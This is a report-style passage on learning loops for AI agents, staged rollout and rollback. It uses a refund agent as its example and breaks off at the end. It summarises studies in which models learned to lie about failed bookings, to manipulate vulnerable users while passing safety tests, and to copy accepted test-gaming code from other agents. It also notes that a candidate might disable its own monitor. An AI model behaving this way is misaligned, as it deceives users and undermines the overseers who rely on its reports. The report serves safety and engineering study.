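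Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step between collecting the data and calculating the reward may have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it just earns the model a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

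Real use removes some opportunities to cheat. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks to get a better reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives examples from artificial tasks, many of which involved rebuilding a deleted feature. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. A customer's project doesn't usually contain a hidden answer like this.

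But users can report only what they notice and dislike. Cursor says its monitoring, not user complaints, caught the model avoiding risky edits. At Meta, real users gave more hearts to the model that said goodbye unnecessarily.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found a more serious version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book travel and the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

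In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encourage them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as before training.

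This behaviour would also look good in a live trial. If the share of good ratings from the vulnerable 2% of users rose from 20% to 90% and nobody else's ratings changed, the overall share would rise by 1.4 percentage points. The extra good ratings would come from the users whom the model harmed, so nobody would file a bug report.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this during training. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Removing harmful examples with a judge model worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

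The researchers designed the users' weaknesses, and the models were small by current standards, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Programmers may also be harder to fool than people seeking emotional support, because faulty code often fails when they run it. Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing where users soon find out whether the work was good. It is much weaker for a refund agent, because a customer who gets a refund the rules don't allow has no reason to complain.

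Later studies support parts of this result, although they don't repeat the experiment with real users. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports training four larger open-weight models on conversations that simulated users preferred. Models trained with biased users became more dishonest than those trained with normal users.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without further training. Each model received an operator's instructions with a sales goal that the customer couldn't see, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to pursue it. In one example, an airline's assistant had to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. It told a customer who was short of money to take the voucher because money was tight. Without the goal, the same model recommended the refund every time.

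Jiang and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Sabour and others in which people took advice from GPT-4o advisers that had a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. This is direct evidence that users can fail to notice when an assistant is working against them.

### What agents lose while they learn

An agent can also get worse without exploiting its reward, because nothing in a loop preserves behavior that its tests don't measure. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild case at Cognition, which makes programming agents. An early checkpoint of its new model scored 11% higher than the previous model on a programming benchmark, but it overthought problems and checked its own work excessively.

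A loss of safety is more serious. Shao and colleagues call this kind of unintended, harmful change "misevolution" and studied it separately in models, memory, tools and workflows.

The researchers tested several models that had trained on tasks the models generated themselves. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between writing coding problems and solving them. All the models became less safe after this training, even where the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers checked one model every ten steps during a 200-step run and found that its safety declined gradually. Another model, trained to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

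A coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds repairing software and recording in its memory the strategies that worked. Its weights stayed the same. When researchers then asked it to write harmful code, it refused 99.4% of requests without these notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests on which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% without the notes to 20.6% with them. With the notes, it neither refused nor produced working harmful code on about a quarter of requests.

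A program called AFlow rearranged the steps in a coding agent's workflow to raise its score on ordinary programming problems. The best arrangement produced three answers and chose among them. The selection step could favour the most detailed answer, and a detailed answer to a harmful request can do more damage. The agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

To study tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could write a tool for it. The second was similar but risky, such as unpacking an archive that contained a file path designed to reach private system files. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, and even the most careful model rejected only 7.3% of them.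 Both tests show that agents readily adopt unsafe tools, but neither compares agents before and after learning, so they can't show that learning made the agents less careful.

Another memory experiment is closer to the refund agent. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a record of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the agent offered only reassurance and deep breathing to a person who had been shot. None of the models gave an unsafe answer without these records, but with them the unsafe rate averaged 71.8%.

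The researchers also ran a simulated service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This shows that a single rewarded mistake can be enough to make an agent unsafe, although one agent and ten test requests are too few to show how common such collapses are.

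Shao and colleagues then tried simple instructions as a remedy. For memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, and to decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to consider safety.

| Agent and measure | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
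| Coding agent with memory: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Agents with rated memories: unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Coding agent with a new workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Coding agent with a new workflow: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The refusal rate of the coding agent with memory had fallen by 45 points, and the instruction recovered only 12.5 of them. For a model trained by Absolute-Zero, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the model's original level. The best result was for outside software, where telling Qwen3-235B to first assess a project's safety raised its refusals of malicious projects from 7.3% to 69%.

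### Follow-up studies in 2026

Newer models have the same problem with rated memories. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* repeats that test on 11 of them. In the customer-service cases, ten models gave almost no unsafe answers without the memories and 90–100% unsafe answers with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any of the four fields. A safety instruction helped some models in sales, but in customer service the ten affected models still gave unsafe answers 70–100% of the time. Two models did worse in sales with the instruction, by 20 points each, but with only about ten cases per field, that is a difference of two answers and could be chance.

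These memories rewarded bad behaviour, which agents then copied, but memories of harmless tasks can also make agents less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect experience from ordinary web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. All seven became less safe. On one set of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 51%.

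The content of the memories caused this. They consisted of ways to get tasks done, which made the agent more inclined to act when it should have refused. Because models can handle long inputs less well, the researchers also tested whether the longer prompt was responsible. They replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the rate was 38%, almost the same as at the start. Retrieving more memories at a time made the effect stronger, and the agent did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

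Zhao and colleagues also tried adding memories of harmful requests that the agent had refused. This limited the loss of safety, but the agent did worse on harmless tasks because it refused too much. A refund agent with many stored refusals might start rejecting valid claims.

A loop that prunes its memory can also delete safety rules. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a system that keeps the memories most helpful for tasks will gradually drop those that only prevent harm. For example, a note telling the refund agent never to read out a customer's full address would not raise its success rate, so the loop could delete it, and later versions would have no record of the rule.

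Learning from experience doesn't always reduce safety. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also describes agents that spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite their own core instructions. When four models used the instructions that one agent had rewritten, attacks with hidden commands succeeded 3 to 20 percentage points less often than before. There were only 30 attacks, so the smallest drop is a single attack. Many popular posts on the network were about security, which may explain the improvement. Like the results of Zhao and colleagues, this suggests that the effect on safety depends on what the experience contains.

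### Cheating that spreads through shared records

When many agents share a record of past work, one agent's bad shortcut can influence all of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the faulty test.

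When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, along with an automatic label of "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated after seeing an accepted cheat wrote their own code instead of copying their teammate's.

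Vaid then varied what agents saw alongside the same cheat:

- **Reversed acceptance.** A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
- **Rejection by a reviewer.** An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.
- **A warning from an honest agent.** When a teammate warned about the faulty test in the team chat, 20% cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

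Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission to cheat, and the code shows them how. This would explain why rejecting a cheat helps only partly, since other agents can still learn from its code how to pass the test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid considers it an open question whether a cheat in long-term memory would have lasting effects. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

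Even so, a shared memory for the refund agent would store much the same information as Vaid's record. Suppose the workflow allows late refunds only if the agent marks the item as damaged. One copy of the agent marks an undamaged item as damaged to please a customer, the refund goes through, and the customer gives a thumbs-up. If the memory stores this case as a success, every other copy can retrieve the method and the apparent approval.

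Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the shop, this would mean checking a case against the photographs and the policy before storing it as an example. Keeping rejected shortcuts out of the shared memory would also be sensible, although Vaid hasn't tested whether removing them stops the spread. A short written lesson may be safer to share than the full record of a case, because little cheating carried over through notes.

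### Controls that these cases support

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence". A release gate therefore needs separate safety tests that can block a candidate however well it does on everything else. For the refund agent, one such test could check that it doesn't offer refunds to customers who only want to know where their parcel is. If it offers none in 300 cases, the shop can be 95% confident that it would offer a refund in fewer than about 1% of similar cases.

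The shop should test vulnerable customers as a separate group. If the agent misbehaves only with the 2% of customers who mention distress or debt, a random sample of 300 would include about six of them. The shop should also include safety among the protected abilities it compares with a fixed earlier version. In the simulated service agent, behaviour collapsed within ten rounds of new memories, so the shop should run the safety tests on saved copies of the memory about once a day and before each release.

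The second control is to keep some measures out of the learning process. Cursor caught Composer's avoidance of risky edits by tracking how often it made any edits. The shop could track how many unrequested refunds the agent offers, the average amount it pays and the share of cases it passes to staff. The shop should keep these figures out of the reward and away from the optimiser. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, once a judge's verdicts determined what the model learned from, the model shifted to manipulation that the judge was less likely to catch.

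People have to do some of this checking. Jiang and colleagues used judge models to classify whether a sales reply exploited something the customer had disclosed, and the judges averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but they did worse on kinds of vulnerability that weren't in their training data. Staff at the shop could read a random sample of conversations each week, plus extra conversations with customers who mention hardship.

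The third control is to take qualitative reports seriously, as OpenAI now says it will. At Meta, too, researchers learned what had changed in the model by reading its conversations. But testers may dislike a new version for no good reason, and OpenAI doesn't report how often their unease about earlier updates proved unfounded. A vague report could therefore delay a release without cancelling it, while someone turns the report into a specific test. OpenAI's staff, for example, could have given the old and new models the same messages from users with mistaken beliefs or reckless plans and counted how often each model agreed.

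## Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

Offline tests can miss harm that appears only when an agent works with real customers, live tools and other software that is changing too. Operators therefore release a candidate in stages, so that a fault reaches few people before they return to the current version. For the refund agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | Who gets the candidate's replies | What it adds to offline tests | What it can miss |
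|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nobody | Today's real requests, speed and cost | How customers react |
| Canary | About 5% of customers | Live tools, real reactions, severe faults | Small or rare harm |
| Randomised comparison | Up to half of customers, chosen at random | A measured difference in outcomes | Slow effects |
| Waiting period | The same customers, with no further changes | Late complaints, long sessions, growing memory | Harm that nobody reports |
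| Full release | Everyone | Rare requests and full load | Small changes, because no group still uses the old version |

### Running the candidate unseen

In a shadow run, the candidate handles the same requests as the current version, but nobody acts on its decisions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow runs for high-risk uses. For the refund agent, a shadow run would produce up to 10,000 pairs of decisions a day. If the two versions disagreed on 3% of them, staff could review a sample of those 300 cases.

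The candidate must not pay real refunds during a shadow run, so a simulated payment system has to respond to its requests. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives three reasons to avoid live tools in large tests: rate limits, accidental changes to customers' data, and the frequent lack of an isolated test environment. It used a language model to simulate 281 production tools instead. As in reruns, the shadow conversation also diverges from the real one once the candidate asks a question the real customer never answered.

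OpenAI avoids diverging conversations by replaying one reply at a time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A judge model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the model's release, in its replies to real users. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also cover, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

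The replay was less reliable for exact rates. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would show one kind of reward hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live one, such as tools that depend on outside data. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. A shadow run of the refund agent could therefore reveal large changes, but it would be weak evidence that a rare failure had not become more common.

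### How many tasks a canary needs

The shop has to decide how small a rise in failures it wants to detect. If p₁ is the current failure rate and p₂ the raised one, the number of tasks that each version must handle is about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 5% to 6%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.1039 / 0.0001, or about 6,400 tasks per version.

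| Failure rate rises from 5% to | Tasks per version | Time with 500 canary tasks a day | Time with an even split of 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6,400 | 13 days | 31 hours |
| 7% | 1,740 | 3.5 days | 8 hours |
| 10% | 340 | 16 hours | Under 2 hours |

If the shop compared the canary with all 9,500 other daily tasks, it would need only about 3,600 canary tasks, or just over a week. This works only if the shop assigns customers to the canary at random. Either method takes another seven days because the shop has to wait for complaints.

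*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* repeats the common advice to run a canary on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. For the refund agent, that would be 500 to 2,000 tasks. With a comparison group of the same size, the shop would detect a rise to 6% only about 17% to 40% of the time. A short canary can catch severe faults, but passing it is little evidence that a candidate is as good as the current version.

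Giving the candidate more traffic shortens the trial without changing how many tasks it has to handle. At a 6% failure rate, those 6,400 tasks include about 64 extra failures whether they take 13 days or 31 hours. But more traffic increases the harm from severe faults and from failures that are discovered late. If the candidate kept serving customers during the week's wait for complaints, it would add about 35 extra failures with 5% of traffic and 350 with half. The shop could start with a small share of traffic to catch severe faults, widen the trial to measure small ones, and then return to the current version while the complaints come in.

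### When releases come faster than results

If a loop released a candidate every five hours, the interval at which Cursor produces new checkpoints, each refund canary would receive about 104 tasks. That is enough to reliably detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to about 15%. Even if the canary received half of all traffic, the failure rate would have to reach about 7.7% to be detected reliably. Five releases that each added 0.2 percentage points would raise the failure rate by one point, and the canaries would probably miss all five increases.

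The shop could combine several changes into one weekly candidate, or it could release changes quickly based on offline tests and keep a random group of customers on last month's version. Comparing that group with the other customers would measure the combined effect of the month's releases, but the shop would learn of any harm late and would still have to find out which release caused it. A company with far more traffic can detect smaller effects in the same time.

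Canaries also delay good candidates. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage canary with rollback on prediction models for 13 data streams. When the penalty for retraining a model was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the net result on 11 of the 13 streams. When the retraining penalty was higher, the full system beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. Even on a stream deliberately corrupted to show the value of rollback, the full system did worse than policies that simply retrained.

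Those experiments counted every wrong prediction equally, and no prediction triggered a payment. A canary is easier to justify for an agent whose mistakes are expensive or hard to reverse. A shop might reasonably skip a long canary for a small change to the agent's greeting but require one for a change to when the agent pays.

### Checking results during the trial

The figure of 6,400 tasks assumes a single test at the end. In practice, people want to test sooner, and each extra test raises the false-alarm rate, as it does when testing repeatedly for drift. According to Spotify's *peeking problem*, testing five times at the 5% level gives a false-alarm rate of about 14%.

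Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated a more extreme case at Netflix, with 100 canaries in which both versions were identical. They ran each test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 57 and 64 of the 100 runs. A sequential test, which accounts for repeated looks as sequential drift detectors do, raised none.

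In one canary at Netflix, a bug stopped videos from playing on some devices, and the sequential test detected it in 11 seconds. The company's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Netflix receives a constant stream of data, whereas a 5% canary of the refund agent handles about one task every three minutes. With a sequential test, the shop could stop a disastrous candidate within hours, but detecting a one-point rise would still be slow.

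The shop also needs a rule for ending a trial that finds nothing wrong. Lindon and colleagues end the trial when the data rule out any difference larger than a tolerance the developer sets. Without such a rule, a test that stops only when it detects a problem might run indefinitely on a harmless candidate.

Spotify's *The Peeking Problem 2.0 (Part 1)* warns that even sequential tests can raise too many false alarms if they include users whose results are still accumulating. The shop avoids this by counting only tasks that are at least seven days old.

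LinkedIn took these precautions when it tested its support agent. Wang and colleagues planned a four-week trial, corrected for checking the results early, and stopped after two weeks. Each user stayed with one version throughout, so their experience of one version did not affect the results for the other. The refund agent's trial should also assign versions by customer rather than by message, because a customer may write several times about the same parcel.

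LinkedIn had about 43,000 question conversations with the old system and 46,000 with the new one. About 360 with each system would have been enough to detect the 9-point gain, but the larger samples made it possible to measure the gain to within 0.6 points. The company also tracked transfers to staff, ratings, response times, satisfaction and moderation incidents, and none got worse.

### When to stop, and what to record

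Lonkar's Evidence-Governed Evolution describes a canary procedure, though nobody has yet tested it on a real agent. The operator freezes the candidate, tests it offline and then runs it within fixed limits, which can cover the share of requests, customers, available tools, number of tool calls, data, running time and budget. For an agent that can change records or trigger outside actions, Lonkar suggests that a shadow run or human approval of each action may be more suitable than live execution.

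The operator also assigns each change a risk level before testing. A wording change might be low risk, a change to memory retrieval medium risk, and a change to payment permissions high risk. The level determines how large the canary release is, how long it runs, and who may order a rollback.

Lonkar requires the stop conditions to be fixed in advance. For the refund agent, they might be:

- **A forbidden action.** Software stops the canary at once if the candidate pays over £200 without approval or pays the same refund twice.
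- **An operational limit.** Software stops it if tool errors double, or if total refunds pass a daily ceiling. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also lists data-leak alerts and unusual patterns of tool calls as rollback triggers.
- **A higher failure rate.** Software stops it when the sequential test finds that the candidate fails more often than the current version.
- **A serious report.** Any member of staff on duty can pause it while someone investigates.

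The first two kinds of check don't depend on outcomes, so they can work within minutes. The software that stops the canary must be independent of the candidate, which might otherwise switch it off or alter its readings.

An automatic system can stop a rollout by mistake. According to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), Stripe released changes to its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases (18%). Stripe didn't report how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

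For each canary, Lonkar recommends recording:

- a hash (a fingerprint computed from the files) of the candidate and of the current version
- the start and end times and the number of tasks
- the measured results and any alerts
- the reason for any rollback, and any actions taken to repair the damage.

The candidate must not change itself during the trial. If it did, the trial would no longer be testing the version that passed the offline tests, and the results would mix several versions. Lonkar treats each changed version as a new candidate unless the operator has a separately justified method for testing an agent that learns as it works. For the refund agent, the simplest way to follow this rule is to let the candidate read its memory during the canary but store new notes elsewhere until the trial ends.

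After a rollback, the loop shouldn't immediately train a replacement on the same data. Sadeghian and colleagues pause retraining for a period that depends on what caused the rollback. If the cause was corrupted data, retraining waits until the data recover or a long time limit expires. If the new model was simply worse, a severe decline in the restored model's performance can end the pause early.

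### Three regressions in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic released three changes that made Claude Code worse for some users:

| Change | Live | Days until reversal or repair | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle period | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | The same models, in sessions idle for over an hour |
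| Limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. At the high setting, it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Internal tests had shown that the medium setting slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the lower intelligence. After complaints, the company made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the medium default, and Anthropic eventually reversed the change of default.

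The deletion was meant to reduce the cost of resuming an idle session by clearing old reasoning once. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Users noticed that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and internal use by Anthropic staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

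The length limit, a two-sentence prompt edit, passed weeks of internal testing because the original evaluations were too narrow. Engineers found a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only when they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days. Since each change affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo independently analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims. Still, an operator could track this kind of behavior from the first hours of a canary, because measuring it doesn't require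 outcome data.

Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. It also promised to run broad tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, measure the effect of each line, and restrict changes meant for one model to that model. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might reduce a model's intelligence.

A gradual rollout can miss a fault that is too rare to show up in a canary, and that fault can become serious when something else changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults from August 2025, when the company already used small canary groups. One bug sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. At that rate, a refund canary with 500 tasks would include about four affected ones. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made the bug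 more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests.

People made all three of the 2026 changes, so the case isn't evidence about what a learning loop does. The narrow tests and overlapping releases would matter at least as much in an automated loop, which makes more changes. An optimiser that tries hundreds of prompt lines is more likely than an engineer to find one that passes the tests but harms something the tests don't measure. A loop that rewards speed could also repeat the mistake over reasoning effort without anyone deciding to make that trade-off. To estimate the effect of each change separately, the shop can try one change at a time or assign each change to customers independently at random.

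### What rollback cannot undo

A 13-day canary with a 6% failure rate would produce about 390 failures, and rollback wouldn't reverse any of them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that actions on outside systems often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't control those systems. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers include a rollback mechanism.

The usual remedy is a compensating action, such as paying a customer whom the agent wrongly refused. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions beforehand by whether they can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. The shop can correct a wrong refusal fairly easily, but it may not recover a wrong payment and can't unsend an email.

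Restoring a saved state can cause an agent to repeat an action. If the shop restores an agent to the moment before a payment and lets it continue, the agent may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that prevent this by recording which actions have already taken effect. The shop could also give each refund a unique reference that the payment system accepts only once. Staff would still have to compare the agent's records with the actual payments.

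A fault can persist after a rollback if it was saved to memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a complete rollback must remove abandoned turns from the session history and undo uncommitted writes to persistent memory. Suppose a bad candidate stores a note that customers who mention a birthday deserve late refunds. If the candidate and the current version share a memory, the current version may follow the note too. The two versions would then look more alike during the trial, and the current version would keep following the note after the rollback. Storing the candidate's notes separately prevents both problems. Restoring an old copy of a shared memory would remove the bad note, but it would also delete useful notes the current version had saved since the copy was made.

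Some agents can't easily be tested with a canary release. *MOSS* (2026) describes a personal agent that rewrites its own source code. Each user has one copy, tied to that user's sessions, memory and credentials, so there is no traffic to split. The user decides when to install a new version, and the system keeps a separate record of the last version that worked. The system carries memory over unchanged from one version to the next, so notes written by a bad version could remain after a rollback.

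The canary's traces can also enter the next round of training. In 13 days, the refund canary would produce 6,500 of about 130,000 traces, or 5%. If the candidate gave refunds too readily, pleased customers would rate it well, and it could supply more than 5% of the examples marked as successes. Since each trace is linked to its version, the shop can keep a rejected version's apparent successes out of training until staff have checked them. If a training round has already used bad examples, the shop has to restore the earlier weights as well as the prompt.

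### What to version together

One release number should identify everything that affects the agent's behaviour: the model and its settings, the prompt, skills, tools, workflow, memory, search index and policy documents. Lonkar adds the memory's format, the routing settings and any steps for converting data back. The record should also identify the judge model and the test set, because scores from different judges may not be comparable.

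Restoring one part alone can create a combination that nobody has tested. For example, an old prompt that tells the agent to read dates day first will fail with a new tool that writes the month first. paddo describes a similar problem in an October 2025 outage of Microsoft's Azure Front Door. Valid settings, applied across two versions of the control system, triggered a dormant bug, and the outage lasted eight and a half hours. Microsoft had a staged rollout and a saved configuration known to work, but no test that covered both versions together.

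An old configuration may also contain old rules. If the shop restored October's prompt in late November, the agent would go back to refusing returns after 30 days. The shop should keep the return period in a separate policy document with its own version history, and combine the restored prompt with the current policy. LinkedIn also keeps a fallback set of help articles known to be safe. When a search index became polluted and rebuilding it would have taken hours, engineers redirected searches to that set, which cut recovery to minutes.

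Lonkar recommends testing the recovery procedure before deployment. The test might reveal that the supplier no longer offers the old model. After a rollback, the shop should also confirm that the change took effect. InfoQ reports that one Claude Code user still found the length instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. A simple check is to rerun a few cases that the two versions handled differently and see whether the decisions match the old version's.

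## Who approves a change: automation, human review and law

After a candidate passes its tests and canary release, either software or a person has to promote it. Operators can automate every promotion or require human approval for every change. Intermediate options are to let people veto changes only over certain risks, require approval only for certain kinds of change, or approve a whole class of changes in advance.

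### The case for automation and the case for people

Waiting for approval can do harm. When the shop extended its return period, the agent wrongly refused about 150 late returns a day. If a correction passes its tests on Friday evening and the approver comes back on Monday morning, the wait causes about 375 more wrong refusals. Review also takes staff ten hours a day if the optimiser proposes 20 edits daily and each needs half an hour to review properly. Delay also makes the data stale in loops that train the model's weights, as Cursor's does every five hours.

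One argument for human approval is that it makes a named person accountable for the change. That person can explain to a customer or a court why the shop changed its agent, and can stop the change if the explanation isn't good enough. Another is that people may notice faults that no metric shows, as OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* argues for requiring a developer's approval because some proposed fixes passed the evaluation but caused regressions on inputs it didn't cover.

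However, reviewers can't always tell what a change will do by reading it. Someone who knows the refund policy may notice that "approve any return within 60 days" wrongly includes clearance goods, but nobody could find that mistake in a list of new model weights. Reviewers can also miss mistakes in code, as they did when they approved the Claude Code change that kept deleting the model's reasoning. Human review is most useful when the change is readable and the reviewer knows something that the tests don't cover.

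### What two vendors recommend

AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises against changing an agent's behaviour at run time without first validating the change offline. Feedback is noisy, and a bad automatic update can affect every copy of the agent at once. AWS recommends offline tests followed by gradual rollout, but doesn't ask for a person to approve each change. It lists less manual work among the benefits.

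Microsoft leaves the decision to a developer. Its Foundry platform includes Agent Optimizer, a tool that searches for better configurations. According to Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, the tool never changes a production agent automatically. In *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft describes the loop around it:

1. A schedule or an alert starts a cycle. The team checks whether a tool outage, a new mix of requests or a change to the grader explains the problem.
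2. The system samples recent conversations, and people review the labels.
3. Agent Optimizer searches for better instructions, skills, tool descriptions and models.
4. Release software opens a pull request, a proposed change that an engineer can inspect before accepting it.
5. The software promotes the candidate only if it passes a held-out set of regression tests.

The customer has to supply much of what is needed to check and approve a change, including a safe environment for testing tools, reviewed labels, release rules and canary routing. Two companies could therefore use the same product with very different safeguards. Agent Optimizer's newest features were still in preview in late November 2026.

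### AskALCF: experts explain the errors

Argonne National Laboratory in the US runs an assistant that answers questions from users of its supercomputers. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) describe a second program that reads the assistant's logs and traces each failed answer to missing documentation, failed search, the prompt, the model or a tool, so that the right team can fix the cause.

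Experts review a sample of these diagnoses. When they disagree with one, they record the correct cause and explain the program's error in writing. The explanation suggests which rule or instruction to change. If a reviewer doesn't answer, the case stays "uncertain" and never counts as agreement.

Someone then proposes one limited change to the diagnostic program. Before testing it, they name the target cases it should correct and the control cases it should leave alone. The team accepts the change only if the targets improve and the controls stay stable. The team accepted three changes and rejected nine. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 cases, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 that were held out.

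The researchers also tested an edit that didn't alter the meaning of the instructions, to see how much results vary by chance. It changed 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another, and only two diagnoses changed in both. The second and third accepted changes each raised agreement by three cases. Gains that small could be due to chance, so the case for these two changes depends on the targets the team named beforehand.

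In another experiment, the team edited the assistant's own prompt to stop it from asking unnecessary questions. The table shows the results for 288 user questions:

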